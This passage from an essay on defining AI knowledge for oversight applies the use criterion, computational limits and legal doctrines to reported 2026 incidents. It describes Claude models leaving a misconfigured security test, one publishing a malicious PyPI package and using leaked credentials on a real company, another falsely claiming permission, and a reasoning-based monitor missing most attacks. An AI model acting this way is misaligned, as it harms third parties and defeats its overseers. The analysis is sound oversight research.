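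The use criterion suits the first problem. The launch looks good only because the sensors will keep giving normal readings, so the system's choice depends on that fact and earns a higher score because of it. A reporter that disclosed everything the system used would have to disclose that the sensors will keep giving normal readings, whether or not we count the system as also knowing how a row of dominoes will fall.

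Demski's burglar example is less clear-cut than it seems. If the predictor's forecast takes the trick into account, the predictor knows about it by the use criterion, even though the system doesn't use that knowledge when it chooses a plan. The criterion doesn't help when no part of the system uses the information. Suppose the camera shows an open skylight, but the forecast would be the same if the skylight were closed. A little more processing would have connected the skylight with a break-in. By the use criterion, the system didn't know about the break-in and its reporter has omitted nothing, but the owner would still say that the system should have noticed.

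To judge what a system could have worked out with little computation, its owner needs a standard. Demski suggests L-knowledge, because when a system has L-knowledge of a fact, some close version of the system takes that fact into account. But the formula counts some computations that would take millions of years as little computation, so a direct limit on running time would be better.

The limit could also depend on what is at stake. If a check costs €1 in computing and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving a €1 million diamond, it saves €100 on average and is worth making. A check that costs €1,000 is not. This standard depends on the owner's interests as well as on the model, which would be odd in a definition of knowledge but is reasonable in a definition of negligence.

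An overseer can apply both standards and respond differently to each failure. The overseer has reason to suspect concealment if a model leaves out something it used, but more computation or better training may help if the model missed something it could easily have worked out.

### Plans that rely on a hidden fact

Demski hoped that one definition would be enough. He conjectured that a system whose plans rely on X also has L-knowledge of X at some fairly low limit. Relying on X means roughly that the system would act differently if X were different, while pursuing similar ends. If the conjecture is right, a reporter that delivered all the L-knowledge up to that limit would expose every case of malign use.

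The conjecture is plausible in simple cases. If the SmartVault opens the skylight only when the guard is asleep, a short program can determine from the plan whether the guard is asleep. The conjecture is less plausible for a fact that affects millions of plans in different ways, because a program that recovered the fact from any of those plans might have to be nearly as long as the planner.

A system can also plan around an uncertain estimate, such as being 95% sure that the guard is asleep. L-knowledge allows no error, so the only program that qualifies may be one with the answer for this situation built in. The conjecture may therefore be false for ordinary uncertain estimates, or true for a reason that doesn't help the owner.

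If the conjecture is false, L-knowledge can be both too broad and too narrow for the same system. A reporter could fully satisfy the definition by giving the factors of a very large number, without mentioning the sleeping guard. The argument that over-counting is safe would also fail, since it assumes that the broad definition includes everything the system really knows. An overseer would need a separate rule requiring disclosure of whatever information the system used.

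### Knowledge in the law

Courts have long had to separate what someone knew from what they could have found out. Besides actual knowledge, they recognise wilful blindness, where someone strongly suspects something and deliberately avoids confirming it. They may also hold people responsible for what they *should* have known, meaning what a reasonable person in their position would have realised. An overseer could treat information a model used as actual knowledge, and conclusions it could have drawn with little computation as things it should have known.

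The problem of the unjoined pair arises in companies when different employees each know one of two related facts and nobody puts them together. According to LexPlug's *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A*, James McDonough visited one of the bank's branches 31 times between May 1983 and July 1984 to withdraw large sums in cash. The bank had to report any cash withdrawal of more than $10,000, even if the customer used several cheques that were each for less. An employee knew about the withdrawals but not about the duty to report them, while other employees knew about the duty. The trial judge told the jury to treat the bank's knowledge as the sum of what all its employees knew, and the First Circuit appeal court upheld the conviction in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987).

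The legal doctrine of collective knowledge adds together what a company's employees know and attributes the total to the company. Covington's *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (2026) notes that the doctrine appears only sporadically in the case law. The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis explains in *Getting Comfortable with Collective Knowledge* that under the usual rule, a prosecutor has to find one employee who had all the relevant knowledge, so a company wins whenever that knowledge is spread among several people. Adding everyone's knowledge together solves that problem, but many critics think it attributes too much knowledge to companies. An overseer can make the same two errors with a model, attributing too little knowledge to it when the relevant information is spread across its parts, or too much when all the information is added together.

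Diamantis's own proposal comes close to saying that a company knows whatever it could easily work out from the information it has. *Functional Corporate Knowledge* opens with a person who receives $1.61, $2.37 and $0.96. Most people wouldn't yet know whether they had five dollars, although a few seconds with pen and paper would show that they had $4.94. Diamantis makes effort and obviousness part of the test for what a company knows. In *Toward More Efficient Corporate Knowledge* (2018), on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, he adds that the test should vary with a company's industry, size and complexity, whereas the existing rules treat all companies alike. *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm*, an essay on corporate crime, recommends the collective doctrine where a company's internal controls have become too weak for the complexity that the law requires them to handle.

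The comparison with models helps sort cases, but it fails in several ways. The threat of a fine gives a bank a reason to put the employee who sees the withdrawals in touch with the one who knows the rule. A model can't rearrange its own layers in response to a fine, but its developer can change how it is trained, as Zhang and colleagues did to get a small network to combine facts. A penalty therefore makes more sense for the developer, even though the developer may know neither fact.

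A court can also question each of the bank's employees, whereas the parts of a network are not witnesses with knowledge of their own. The nearest equivalent in a network may be one model inside another. Christiano and colleagues consider a predictor that works out what objects are in a scene and then trains a small model to simulate them faster. The small model could hold information that a reporter for the predictor misses, so it might need its own reporter. Christiano and colleagues had very little idea how hard this would be. A system of several communicating models would resemble the bank more closely.

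The law's "reasonable person" standard also has no equivalent for models. GPT-6 Astra can work out in its activations what the slightly older GPT-5.6 Sol has to write down, so a standard based on one would be wrong for the other. But while a court can't rerun events, researchers can return a model to the moment before it acted, change the evidence it is given, and see whether it does the same thing.

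### What the models knew in the 2026 incidents

Anthropic did this after its Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security tests. In each test, a model had to find a piece of secret information on a fictional company's computers. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error left them connected. Anthropic first described the events in July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which said that the models believed the systems they attacked were part of the exercise, arguably with good reason.

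In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment that added a fourth incident and withdrew that conclusion. Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on their reports of those beliefs. Its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it. One leaked credentials, which Mythos 5 used to enter a security company's database. Early on, the model had written that the registration page seemed to be on the real internet and that, if so, publishing there would be a real attack and not okay. In its next step, it was fairly confident that the internet was simulated.

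If knowledge is closed under consequence, then surprisingly Mythos 5 did not know that these systems were real, because a perfect copy of the internet would have produced the same evidence. Under a standard based on probability, it is more likely to count as knowing. Suppose the model began with odds of 999 to 1 in favour of a simulation, and each piece of evidence was three times as likely to come from a real system. After seven independent pieces, the odds would be about 2 to 1 that the systems were real. But the pieces were not fully independent, since anyone who built a good simulation would have faked many of them together.

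By an elicitation standard, the model knew. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence on its own and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged that 79% came from a real system. In the original run, the model's reasoning clearly treated new evidence as a sign of the real internet in only 1% of its actions. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because only the copies were asked directly. The original also had a reason for doubt, since Anthropic had told it there was no internet access. Still, the experiment shows that Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence with very little work.

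The evidence for an explicit internal representation is weaker. Anthropic used a tool that turns activations into plain-language descriptions. In 234 actions, Mythos 5 wrote explicitly that its environment was simulated, and in 44 of these the tool's description indicated that something was real. But the descriptions can contain made-up content, and Anthropic treats the result as only suggestive. Anthropic reports no simple probe for whether the systems were real, so there is no evidence to which a definition based on such probes could be applied.

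The use criterion gives the least expected result, because there is little sign that Mythos 5's plan depended on whether PyPI was real. Anthropic reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to its plan, with and without added evidence that the internet was real. The evidence raised the share of reruns in which the model wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. Its actions hardly changed, and it went outside the test environment in about 45% of reruns either way. At other points in the original run, it had noted that its next step would work whether the environment was real or simulated. The plan did depend on some facts about PyPI, such as which email providers the site blocked, so the model knew those by the use criterion. But an overseer who asked only for the information the model had used might never have heard about whether PyPI was real.

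When Anthropic added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so. One explanation is that the model had recognized a real chance of harm all along but would stop only if it was certain. The law calls it recklessness when someone is aware of a serious risk and goes ahead anyway, and Anthropic uses the same word. A definition that allows only "knew" or "did not know" cannot describe this awareness of risk. The overseer would need to ask how likely the model thought it was that the systems were real.

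Mythos 5 should have known its environment was real, if the standard is what it could have worked out with little effort. Wilful blindness is harder to establish. The model never systematically tested whether its environment was real, and it admitted possible harm more often when Anthropic described a question as a private note (27% of the time, compared with 13%). But Anthropic found no evidence that it was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, and a trained habit of explaining evidence away could produce the same behaviour without deliberate avoidance.

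A second model, which Anthropic has not released, did run tests, and wrongly concluded that it was in a replica of the entire internet. It later recognised the name of a real company and stopped attacking it. When Anthropic reran that moment, the model stopped within ten steps only 5.5% of the time, but it never stopped when a fictional name replaced the real one. Its behaviour therefore depended on whether the company was real, but only weakly. The use criterion hardly helps here because it sets no minimum for how strong that dependence must be.

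Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that it had reached a real website, and when asked whether the company was real, it said yes 89% of the time. Adding a record showing that the business was years old made no difference to its attack, but adding a notice that access was not permitted cut the share of reruns in which it touched the site from about 69% to 23%. If only the attack counts as behaviour, the use criterion implies that Opus 4.7 did not know the company was real. That is absurd, because the model had just said it was, so the criterion has to count a model's statements as well as its actions.

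Opus 4.7 wrongly claimed to have permission in 75% of answers. When Anthropic asked who had given permission, and whether it covered a real company's live systems, the model always conceded that it did not. The second question nearly supplied the answer, much as a suggested factor does, so the concession is weak evidence that the model had known this before. It is better evidence of negligence, because a single question corrected the mistake and the model almost never raised that question itself.

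These differences affect which monitors work. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning along with its actions. It flagged about 1% of what Mythos 5 did, because repeated statements in the reasoning that everything was simulated led it to treat the attack as harmless. When the monitor saw only the actions, it flagged about 50%.
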